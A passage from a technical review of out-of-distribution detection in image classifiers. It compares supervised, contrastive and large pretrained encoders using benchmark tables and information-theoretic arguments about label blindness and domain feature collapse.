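| CIFAR-10 | 44.4 | 193.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 1,603.6 |

MoCo's classes were much less distinctive on every dataset. The paper calls these numbers expected values, but its formula adds up the divergences of the classes without dividing by the number of classes. If the table follows the formula, MoCo's divergence per class is 4.4 on CIFAR-10 and only about 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Each CIFAR-100 class would then look almost like the whole dataset, which would help explain why MoCo did so badly there.

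Keshtmand and colleagues also plotted each class's divergence against how often classifiers mistook unusual images for that class. The correlation was negative, so classifiers tended to assign unusual images to the least distinctive classes. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the plot agrees with their hypothesis. This could explain the near OOD results, because a class that differs little from the overall distribution can accommodate many kinds of images, including new classes in a similar style.

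### Do label-free features suit far OOD data?

The results on house numbers depend on the score and metric. MoCo beat cross-entropy on AUROC only when both used Mahalanobis distance, and even then its FPR95 was worse. Cross-entropy with kernel density did better than MoCo with either score.

MoCo also did not do well on some datasets that look very different from the training images. The next table gives AUROC with the Mahalanobis score for greyscale images.

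| Training images | OOD images | Cross-entropy | MoCo | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | 0.929 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 0.656 | 0.398 | 0.625 |
| CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | KMNIST | 0.777 | 0.604 | 0.798 |

MoCo detected handwritten digits almost perfectly when trained on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC on the same digits was only 0.398 when trained on CIFAR-100. That is below chance, meaning that the digits usually scored as more ordinary than CIFAR-100 photographs. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because it has to estimate a covariance matrix for 128 features from only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. But the two supervised networks were scored with the same number of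 CIFAR-100 images and stayed above chance.

Keshtmand and colleagues did not classify these greyscale sets as near or far OOD when the training data were CIFAR photographs. They classified the other ten pairs using a version of the confusion log probability, with a hand-chosen cut-off of −6.5. For six pairs, all the values fall on the far side of the cut-off. MoCo had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy on four of these six and a higher AUROC than supervised contrastive learning on three. CIFAR-10 against house numbers, one of the paper's main examples of far OOD, is not among the six because its values run from −7.25 to −6.27, crossing the cut-off.

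The cut-off is also not comparable across training sets. Winkens and colleagues summed the probabilities of all known classes, whereas Keshtmand and colleagues computed a value for each class. If the same total confusion is spread evenly over 100 classes instead of ten, each value drops by ln 10, or about 2.3. CIFAR-100 pairs therefore look farther apart than equally difficult CIFAR-10 pairs.

Results from other detectors suggest that not all label-free features share MoCo's weakness here. The table compares MoCo with SSD and with the joint training of Winkens and colleagues.

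| Training images | OOD images | MoCo, labels in scoring only | SSD, no labels | Joint training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.908 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.828 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.784 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.783 |

The three detectors differ in network width, training and the layer that supplies the features, so small gaps mean little. But SSD did much better than MoCo on every pair, which shows how much these other choices matter. SSD falls short of joint training by at most 0.007 on house numbers, but by 0.023 and 0.087 on the two CIFAR pairs. This fits the effect of $\lambda$ in joint training. Labels help mainly with new classes in a similar style. Label-free features can match supervised ones on house numbers, but the evidence that they do better on far OOD data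 is weak.

### Can collapse help a detector?

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) studies neural collapse, the tendency of networks trained with labels, late in training, to give all images of a class nearly the same features and to space the class averages evenly. Across the layers of a network trained on ImageNet-100, stronger collapse went with better detection but with worse accuracy when a classifier reused the features for new classes. The argument for richer features implies the opposite for detection, that class collapse should harm it.

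They then built networks with an encoder and a projector. A term in the loss spreads out the encoder's features, and the projector, which has fixed weights, encourages collapse after the encoder. The table shows averages over eight OOD datasets. Lower within-class variability means stronger collapse. The last column gives the error of a classifier trained on the features to recognise the new classes.

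| Network | Features from | Within-class variability | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

The encoder's features contained more information about the new classes, as the last column shows, yet they were worse for detecting those classes. This is partly because Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which is computed only from the network's class scores. Extra information in the features can improve detection with this score only if it affects the class scores. Winkens and colleagues measured distances in the full feature space, which the same information can affect directly. But label smoothing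 improved their results, which is consistent with Harun and colleagues' conclusion that compact classes help detection.

Collapse alone does not explain the differences in detection. A VGG17 with a single-layer projector had slightly stronger collapse than the two-layer version in the table (0.375 against 0.393), but its FPR95 was 87.4%.

A loss that pulls images of a class together may also become harder to train as the number of classes grows. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four losses that use labels, with a ResNet-18 and five runs for each. One was the triplet loss, which is related to supervised contrastive loss. It trains the network to place each image closer to one of the same class than to one of another class, by a set margin. The table gives the AUROC for triplet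 loss and cross-entropy.

| Training images | Near OOD, cross-entropy | Near OOD, triplet | Far OOD, cross-entropy | Far OOD, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.809 | 0.770 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.835 | 0.744 | 0.912 | 0.847 |

The triplet loss had a small advantage with ten classes but was far behind with 200. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy, so the network had not learned the known classes well. Genç and colleagues paired each loss with its usual score, which was nearest-neighbour distance for triplet and the uncertainty of the class probabilities for cross-entropy. They caution that the results describe these pairings and not the losses alone. The study includes no label-free network, so it does not test the claim about far OOD data.

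In most of these comparisons, including CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the two datasets differ in both their classes and the source of their images. In adjacent OOD, only the classes differ, and Yang and colleagues report that detectors trained without labels perform poorly on it.

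## Why do label-free features miss new classes, and class-trained features miss new kinds of image?

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results on adjacent OOD to label blindness, in which label-free features fail to carry information about the classes that define what is in-distribution. They proved that this must happen under certain conditions. A group that included some of the same researchers later proved a similar result about the opposite failure, in which a network trained with class labels loses the information about what kind of image an input is. They call this domain feature collapse, where a domain is a kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides.

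Both proofs follow the same pattern. An image has two independent parts, and the training task depends on only one of them. If the features keep exactly what the task needs, they hold no information about the other part.

| | Label blindness | Domain feature collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | Any task without class labels, such as matching views | Predicting class labels |
| What the features keep | What the task needs, such as who is in the photograph | What separates the classes |
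| What they lose | The class, such as the facial expression | The domain |
| What the detector misses | New classes in the same domain | Images from other domains |

### The argument for label blindness

The theorem rests on four premises:

- An image $x$ consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In photographs of faces, these might be the person and the expression.
- The first part fully determines the training target $y_1$, and the second fully determines the class label $y_2$.
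- The features $z$ are sufficient for the training target, so they keep everything the image reveals about it.
- Training finds the minimal features among all the sufficient ones, by minimising $I(x; z) - \beta I(z; y_1)$, where $\beta$ sets how much usefulness counts against compactness.

It follows that $I(z; x_2) = 0$, so the features hold no information about the class. Yang and colleagues prove this by comparing features that depend on the first part, on the second part and on both. A shorter proof uses the entropy of the features:

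$$H(z) \ge I(z; y_1) + I(z; x_2 \mid y_1) \ge H(y_1) + I(z; x_2)$$

The first inequality holds because the features' information about the target and the second part together cannot exceed the features' own entropy. The second holds because the features are sufficient and the two parts are independent. Features that consist only of the target are also sufficient, and their entropy is $H(y_1)$. Minimal features cannot have higher entropy than that, so the last term must be zero.

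For example, suppose a model is trained to identify which of 1,024 people a photograph shows. Encoding the person's identity takes 10 bits, and encoding which of seven equally common expressions they have would take another 2.8. Identity alone is enough for the task, so the minimal features leave out the expression.

A detector trains on images from only some of the classes. Yang and colleagues use a lemma to show that this selection does not change what the network learns if expression and person are independent. Selecting photographs by expression then leaves the mix of people unchanged, so the training task stays the same and the features still ignore expression.

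An earlier theorem by Marco Federici and others showed that any compression of the data loses information about some possible label. Label blindness adds a condition that identifies which labels the features lose information about.

Contrastive training does not fit the theorem's premises very well. A smile usually survives cropping and recolouring, so both views of a photograph share it. Sufficient features, as Tian and colleagues define them, keep everything the two views share, which would include the smile. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that SimCLR will ignore expressions. A weaker but more plausible argument is that, in a finite collection, the person, the hair and the lighting may already identify almost every photograph, so the network gains almost nothing by also learning the smile. This would be feature suppression, which depends on the dataset and on how training proceeds.

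### Labels that are almost independent of the task

Real labels are rarely completely independent of a training task. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to labels that are nearly independent, a case they call approximate label blindness. For a label $y$ with $|Y|$ possible values and a guess based on the features $z$, it reads

$$H_b(e) + P(e)\log(|Y| - 1) \ge H(y) - I(z; y)$$

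where $P(e)$ is the probability of a wrong guess and $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of whether the guess is wrong. The less the features reveal about the label, the more errors any classifier must make.

A detector has to guess between two values, in-distribution and out-of-distribution, so the term with the logarithm is zero. If both kinds of input are equally common, $H(y)$ is one bit, and the inequality gives the lowest possible error rate for each amount of information:

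| Information in the features | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.01 bits | 44% |
| 0.1 bits | 32% |
| 0.5 bits | 11% |

The inequality guarantees many errors when features carry little information. The converse does not hold, because a score that uses informative features poorly can also produce many errors.

### The adjacent OOD tests

Yang and colleagues tested three datasets in which the classes look alike. One has about 36,000 photographs of faces, grouped into seven expressions. Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car, each defined by make, model and year. Food-101 has 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes. They ran every experiment three times, holding out a different quarter of the classes each time.

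The supervised baseline is a ResNet-50 that treats an input as unusual if its highest class probability is low. Yang and colleagues compared it with SimCLR and with a network that predicts rotations, scoring inputs for both by distances between features. They also tested a diffusion model by hiding parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, having the model fill them in, and measuring how much the result differed from the original. The table shows AUROC.

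| Training | Score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | Highest class probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR | Nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR | SSD (Mahalanobis) | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Predicting rotation | Nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion | Perceptual difference | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

SimCLR performed close to chance on faces and cars. A heat map for one face indicated that its features responded only weakly to the mouth and eyebrows. Predicting rotation fits the theorem's premises better than matching views does, because a photograph's orientation gives little information about the expression or the model of car. Rotation prediction did no better than chance on any of the three datasets.

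Labels improved detection but didn't make it reliable. SimCLR with nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 95.0% on faces, 94.0% on cars and 91.6% on food, while the supervised baseline had 88.2%, 88.8% and 81.1%. Guessing would give 95%.

SimCLR failed only on new classes. With nearest-neighbour distance as the score, it separated faces, cars and food from CIFAR-10 photographs with AUROCs of 0.997, 0.981 and 0.998.

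It also did much better when the classes were less alike. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues hold out classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the same way:

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | Highest class probability | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| SimCLR | Nearest neighbour | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| SimCLR | SSD | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Predicting rotation | Nearest neighbour | 0.714 | 0.481 |

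An aeroplane and a dog differ in shape, colours and background, so a network that learns to tell photographs apart will pick up much of what separates the two classes. The degree of label blindness therefore depends on how closely the classes follow the properties that help with matching.

### How often do adjacent inputs occur?

Yang and colleagues argue that almost no real system can rule out inputs from unfamiliar classes. They prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class, which could then appear later. The proof alone gives their claim little support, because the chance may be tiny. If a class makes up 1% of all inputs, the probability that 1,000 random training images include none of it is about 0.00004.

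Their practical argument is stronger. Datasets are not random samples, if only because nobody can collect data from the future. A dataset of disease scans collected today cannot include a disease that first appears next year, and scans of the new disease may look much like scans of the old ones.

They also describe cases in which label-free detection is safe enough. A collection of Second World War aircraft can be essentially complete, so few new classes can appear. A system that only has to detect whether a patient has any disease still works if it treats a new disease like a known one.

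### Captions as a partial substitute for labels

CLIPN, a version of CLIP adapted to recognise when none of the given class names fits an image, needs no training on the in-distribution images. Yang and colleagues tested a published model with three scoring formulas, two of which appear here:

| CLIPN score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.587 | 0.765 | 0.805 |
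| Agree to differ | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

On cars and food, both scores beat the supervised baseline. On faces, both did worse than it, and one was below chance.

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in CC3M, the captioned web images used to train CLIPN. Images whose captions name a particular car or dish resemble those in the test sets. Images with "angry" in the caption often contain no face, and one shows a fist. The explanation is plausible, but they checked it by looking at examples and did not measure it. If it is right, captions help a detector only when their writers used the class names in the same sense as the people who labelled the test images.

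### Missing information or unused information?

The adjacent tests do not show whether SimCLR's features lack information about expressions. Yang and colleagues changed both the training and the score, using class probabilities for the supervised network and distances for SimCLR. They infer from the near-chance results that the features probably contain little class information, but a distance score can also fail to detect information that the features contain.

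*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that detection can be near chance even when there is plenty of usable information for separating a new class from familiar ones. The study examines a detector that switches off parts of a fine-tuned network and records how its features change. When a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware served as the unfamiliar class, detectors fitted only to familiar text had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained on the recorded changes, with labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text, reached 0.882. Across 19 settings with seven datasets, such classifiers reached 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted without examples of the unfamiliar class closed the gap, although the gap was only about 0.05 for some classes of scanned document. These networks had learned from labels, so the study does not test label blindness itself.

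Balachandran also found that tests with held-out classes can go wrong when the detector has already been trained on those classes. On scanned documents, the detector had an AUROC of only 0.326 for memos, because memos were in its training data and it treated them as normal input. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. Yang and colleagues separate the classes before training, so this error should not affect their results.

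### When do labels help?

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares features learned with and without labels within one theory. It starts from HaoChen and colleagues' network, which links two views if one photograph could produce both. Labels add links between images of the same class. An OOD image is not used in training, and its links to the training images determine its features.

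Suppose the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. A Scottish Fold looks a lot like both, so without labels its features may fall among theirs. Training with labels pulls each breed's features into a tighter group, which can leave the Scottish Fold outside both groups. A dog looks much less like any cat, so its features are separate even without labels.

Du and colleagues measure separation by the error of a linear probe trained to distinguish ID from OOD features. They derive an upper limit on this error for each kind of training, and prove that labels lower the limit by an amount that grows with

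$$\Big[1 + \lVert A_{OI}\rVert^2\big(2N^2 - \lVert A\rVert^2\big)\Big]\lVert q\rVert^2$$

Here $A_{OI}$ contains the links between OOD and ID images, $A$ the links among the $N$ training views without labels, and $q$ the links from each view to the labelled images of each class. The benefit is greatest when the OOD images resemble the training images and the training images have few links among themselves. The proof assumes a large gap between the eigenvalues that the features keep and those they leave out, and it compares bounds on the errors rather than the errors themselves.

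To test the theory, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without labels. For each OOD dataset, they trained the probe on three quarters of the OOD images and tested it on the rest. Training with labels raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890 for CIFAR-10, but only from 0.9996 to 0.9997 for house numbers.

This contrast exaggerates the difference between near and far OOD, because the result for house numbers had almost no room to improve. Du and colleagues also trained the probe on 300,000 unrelated images instead of images of the type being tested. Labels then raised AUROC by 0.123 for CIFAR-10, which is near OOD, and by 0.061 for far OOD, so they helped only about twice as much with near OOD.

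The same experiment is also relevant to label blindness. When the features were learned without labels, the probe's AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.859 if its training included CIFAR-10 images and about 0.55 if it did not. The label-free features contained much of the necessary information, but a probe trained without examples of the new classes, as real detectors usually are, could not extract it.

Yang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that labels matter, but they note that it does not prove that detection must fail without them.

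### The argument for domain feature collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply the argument about independent parts to classifiers. They divide an image into class features $x_y$, which determine its label, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of image. In a dataset of tissue slides, every image is a tissue slide, so knowing this does not help to predict the class. If training finds minimal sufficient features for the class label, then

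$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

and a detector built on those features cannot use the domain. The paper's informal example is Barney, a purple cartoon dinosaur. A network that had learned to tell real animals apart by shape might classify him as a dinosaur without registering that he is purple.

Class-trained features should miss fewer new kinds of image when they are trained on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the classes in these datasets cover many kinds of image and the differences between kinds help to predict the class. Most detection benchmarks use training sets like these, which may be why the problem seldom shows up in their results.

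### Domain Bench

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues assembled Domain Bench, 11 datasets that each contain one kind of image: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite photographs, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks or yoga poses. A third of the classes in each dataset served as in-domain OOD data. The images from other domains included digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

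Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a small version of the label-free encoder DINOv2. They also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with the supervised contrastive loss. The table shows FPR95 averaged over five splits and ten of the datasets, excluding the rock photographs, on which one method behaved unusually.

| Network | Score | Held-out classes | Other domains |
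|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbour | 61.5% | 32.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |

The two DINOv2 rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same starting weights and the same score. Fine-tuning with labels raised the FPR95 for other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% and lowered it for held-out classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. Training on labels made the features better at separating classes but worse at detecting images from other domains.

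Individual results vary widely. The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives an FPR95 of 53% for detecting MNIST digits with a network trained on medical images. In the paper's tables, the MNIST figure is 38.2%, and 53.0% is the average over all eight foreign datasets for the network trained on colon tissue. The same network and score wrongly accepted 96.1% of textures but only 3.3% of chest X-rays.

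The paper argues that collapse also affects closely related domains, which a real system is more likely to encounter. Its evidence is an FPR95 of 41.0% on chest X-rays with ReAct, a score that limits unusually large activations before computing the class scores. But with the same network, the ordinary class-probability score accepted only 3.3% of X-rays, so ReAct caused most of that failure.

### Domain filtering

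Frozen DINOv2 features and class-trained features fail on different inputs, so Yang and colleagues use them one after the other. A domain filter first measures the distance from an input to its 50th nearest training image in the frozen DINOv2 features, and rejects the input if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training images. A second detector then checks the remaining inputs using the class-trained features.

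When the second stage was a nearest-neighbour detector on the fine-tuned ResNet-50, adding the filter lowered FPR95 for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. FPR95 for held-out classes barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. The filter therefore corrects domain feature collapse but does not help detect new classes within the same domain.

Filtering was less effective when the second stage used a Mahalanobis detector, and 11.8% of foreign images still passed. This is puzzling, because an input that the filter rejects should count as out-of-distribution regardless of the second detector's output.

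The filter also has drawbacks. It rejects about 1% of ordinary inputs by design, and a few odd training images can make its threshold too lenient. With the rock photographs, which include a marble countertop, the filter and nearest-neighbour detector together had an FPR95 of 52.5% for other domains. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%.

Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to test whether DINOv2 recognises foreign images only because it saw similar ones in training. They assumed that neither X-rays nor colon tissue were familiar to it. Frozen DINOv2 features separated the two with an FPR95 of 0.1%.

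*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for out-of-distribution detection. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, but an out-of-distribution image can have features close to them. The success of filtering is consistent with this broader criticism, because filtering avoids part of the problem by measuring distance in features that were never fitted to the known classes.

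### What follows if the domain never changes in training?

The theorem on domain feature collapse implies less about unseen domains than it appears to. All training images come from the same domain, so there is no uncertainty about the domain, and its mutual information with any features is zero. This is true even of the raw pixels, which are enough to tell a tissue slide from a handwritten digit.

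The theorem is not trivial in this way because it concerns the domain features $x_d$, which can vary within one domain. For example, the shade of the stain may differ from slide to slide. If shade is independent of the class, minimal features retain no information about it.

But they need to ignore it only on the training images. Suppose the shade always lies between 0 and 1 in training, and a network computes the feature

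$$z = x_y + \max(0,\, x_d - 1)$$

The second term is zero for every training image, so on those images this feature contains only class information, as the theorem requires. For an image from another domain with $x_d = 15$, the feature shifts by 14, and a distance score would easily detect the image. We can conclude that a network misses images from other domains only if we also assume that it keeps ignoring the domain features outside the range it was trained on.

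The argument for label blindness relies on a similar assumption, because a network whose features ignore the difference between smiling and frowning faces might still respond to an expression absent from its training data. The experiments are therefore better evidence for both failures than the theorems.

### Does training reach minimal features?

Ordinary training does not directly minimise the information in the features. A network that gives each of 50,000 training images a slightly different vector retains log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, enough to identify every image, however tightly the classes cluster. Features therefore almost never become minimal in this strict sense. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that real training may not reach minimality, and uses Fano's inequality to handle partial collapse.

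By that inequality, good detection proves that the features contain domain information, but poor detection does not prove that they lack it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the mutual information and that a detector may make poor use of the features.

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 seems to retain domain information that its class probabilities do not reflect. Replacing the class-probability score with Mahalanobis distance, without changing the network, lowered FPR95 for other domains from 38.9% to 16.2%.

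The earlier example with two axes shows how this can happen. Both classes have a spread of 0.2 on the class axis and 3 on the non-label axis, and a foreign image lies at (1, 15). If training shrinks the non-label axis to a hundredth of its size, the spread on that axis becomes 0.03 and the foreign image moves to (1, 0.15). Its straight-line distance to the nearest class mean is now 0.15, less than the 0.20 of a typical ordinary image. Its Mahalanobis distance is still 5, because that score divides by the spread on each axis.

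Detectors often add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the Mahalanobis distance of the foreign image drops to 1.4, against about 0.9 for a typical ordinary image, so most of the signal is lost. Shrinking an axis far enough can therefore hurt detection nearly as much as removing it.

### Suppressed directions

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by part of the same group, describes this effect by dividing the feature space into a class subspace, which contains most of the variation between classes, and the directions perpendicular to it. It argues that training on a single domain shrinks the perpendicular directions, where the difference between domains would show.

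Their theorem states the additional assumption openly. Let $\tau^2$ limit the average squared length of the features outside the class subspace, for both ordinary and foreign images, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much the two groups differ inside it. The average difference between their nearest-neighbour scores, after matching the two sets of scores as closely as possible, is then at most

$$\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

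If both terms are small, the score cannot separate the groups. Training data alone cannot establish whether the terms are small for foreign images, so this has to be tested.

Training weakened the domain information in the perpendicular directions, but measurements on eight datasets indicate that some remained. In 38 of 40 training runs with standard cross-entropy, foreign images had more energy in those directions than ordinary images did.

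Yang and colleagues measure how severe collapse is by dividing the effective rank of the features by the number of classes. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. A ratio near 1 means the features retain almost nothing but the class. The ratio was between 0.86 and 1.15 for six datasets, about 13 for waste and about 62 for rocks. They attribute the two exceptions to the variety of images within each class, and expect standard scores to work better when collapse is mild.

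The Domain Bench results do not support this. The table combines the two papers' figures for fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks and includes FPR95 for images from other domains.

| Training images | Effective rank per class | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | About 1 | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Kidney tissue | About 1 | 31.6% | 3.8% |
| Food | About 1 | 62.7% | 52.1% |
| Waste | About 13 | 33.3% | 13.9% |
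| Rocks | About 62 | 61.8% | 44.2% |

The network trained on rocks had the least collapse but was among the worst at detecting foreign images, while the networks for both kinds of tissue had severe collapse and did well with Mahalanobis distance. The rock network probably did badly because rock photographs vary so much, from close-ups of surfaces to formations in a landscape, that an unrelated photograph does not stand out. Effective rank measures only how much variation remains, so a high rank does not guarantee that foreign images differ from ordinary ones along that variation.

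The 2026 paper also proposes a remedy, teacher-guided training, that needs only one network after training. A frozen DINOv2 encoder supplies features for each training image, and the method removes the directions that separate the classes. The classifier learns to predict what is left, in addition to the class labels. Averaged over the eight datasets, this lowered FPR95 for other domains by 11.6 percentage points with Mahalanobis distance and by 12.9 with nearest neighbours, while detection of held-out classes stayed the same or improved slightly. With a suitable teacher, a single feature space trained on one domain can evidently detect both other domains and new classes better than one trained on labels alone, although *Domain Feature Collapse* had argued that it cannot do both at once.

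## Do encoders trained on very large image collections avoid the trade-off?

Domain filtering worked because a frozen DINOv2 encoder already separated different kinds of images before any fitting to the known classes. By 2026, people often build detectors on such an encoder instead of training a contrastive network on their own images. The best of these encoders detect many new kinds of images almost perfectly and detect new classes far better than SimCLR's features did. But they still miss most new classes when the images come from the same source as the training data.

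### Three families of encoder

CLIP and SigLIP are contrastive in the strict sense, because their losses contain explicit non-matches, namely the captions of other images.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 use student-teacher training (self-distillation), which has no explicit non-matching pairs. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) notes that DINOv3 also uses Gram anchoring. Gram anchoring keeps the similarities between patches of an image close to those of an earlier version of the network.

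Masked-image models such as MAE, BEiT and EVA-02, which learn to predict hidden parts of an image, are not contrastive either. The families overlap, though, since DINOv2 also predicts hidden patches, and EVA-02 learns indirectly from captions by predicting the features that a CLIP-type encoder gives to the hidden parts.

### The same scores on different encoders

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, applied the same scores to 42 public encoders, using the test sets of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the successor to OpenOOD. Two of the scores use class labels. Mahalanobis++ rescales the features to length one and measures the distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance for all classes. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance $d_0$ under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data:

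$$s(z) = \min_c d_c(z)^2 - d_0(z)^2$$

If a feature varies independently of the others, and varies the same way within each class as across the whole dataset, its contributions to the two distances cancel. The score therefore removes much of the random variation that can hide a new class when a detector sums over hundreds of directions.

The table shows AUROC with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as in-distribution data, averaged over two near and three far OOD sets. All seven encoders are "base" size.

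| Encoder | Training | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 0.624 | 0.662 | 0.793 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.877 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 0.895 | 0.913 | 0.893 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 0.829 | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| MAE | Masked images | 0.640 | 0.618 | 0.767 |
| EVA-02 | Masked images | 0.752 | 0.865 | 0.885 |
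| BEiT | Masked images, then labels | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.913 |

DINOv2 did well with every score, but the results for the encoders trained on captions depended heavily on which score was used. With Mahalanobis++, CLIP's FPR95 was 95.2%, no better than guessing, and SigLIP 2's was 87.3%. Relative Mahalanobis lowered these to 73.8% and 46.7%. A likely reason is that these encoders' features vary a lot in ways unrelated to the ImageNet classes, and the other two scores give weight to that variation.

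The nearest-neighbour figures for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 may be wrong. The paper prints exactly the same values for a different benchmark with 200 classes, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

The ranking also changes with the in-distribution data. With CIFAR-100 and Mahalanobis++, CLIP and DINOv2 had almost the same AUROC (0.923 and 0.921), but CLIP had the lower FPR95 (26.7% against 34.9%). Even MAE had an FPR95 of 27.1%. Four of the six OOD sets are far from CIFAR-100, so an encoder can do well on them without making fine distinctions between classes.

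Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for masked-image pretraining in *MOODv2*, saying that training for recognition leads networks to take shortcuts. The ImageNet results only partly support this argument. BEiT did well after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, but MAE, which used no labels, was the worst encoder in the table with two of the three scores. MAE was also trained only on ImageNet, so its result may partly reflect the size of its training collection.

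De la Jara and colleagues also found that the final layer omits some useful information. They trained a small network to predict each layer's features from the previous layer's, and counted an image as more unusual if its features differed more from the predictions. Adding this measure to the nearest-neighbour score lowered DINOv2's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 41.3% to 9.4%. Adding it to Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 across encoders and benchmarks by 5.6 points on far data but only 2.1 on near data. Earlier layers therefore seem to help mostly with new kinds of image.

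### Near and far results as encoders grow

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested frozen DINOv3 encoders of three sizes by fitting one Gaussian to unlabelled features, much as SSD does. The table shows AUROC. SSB-hard contains classes close in meaning to ImageNet classes, and NINCO contains images that its makers checked individually to exclude ImageNet classes.

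| DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Larger encoders were much better on near data and very slightly worse on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the large encoder reached 0.943, compared with 0.696 for SSD and 0.783 for joint training with labels. That result used a second score, ReSCOPED, which uses a small diffusion model trained on the features to judge how typical an input is of the training data. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two scores fell from 0.093 for the small encoder to 0.005 for the large one.

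Features learned without labels are not necessarily poor for detecting new classes. An encoder trained on more than a billion varied photographs has to distinguish many more things than one trained on 50,000 small images, and many of the distinctions it learns are ones people later use to define class labels.

### What fine-tuning changes

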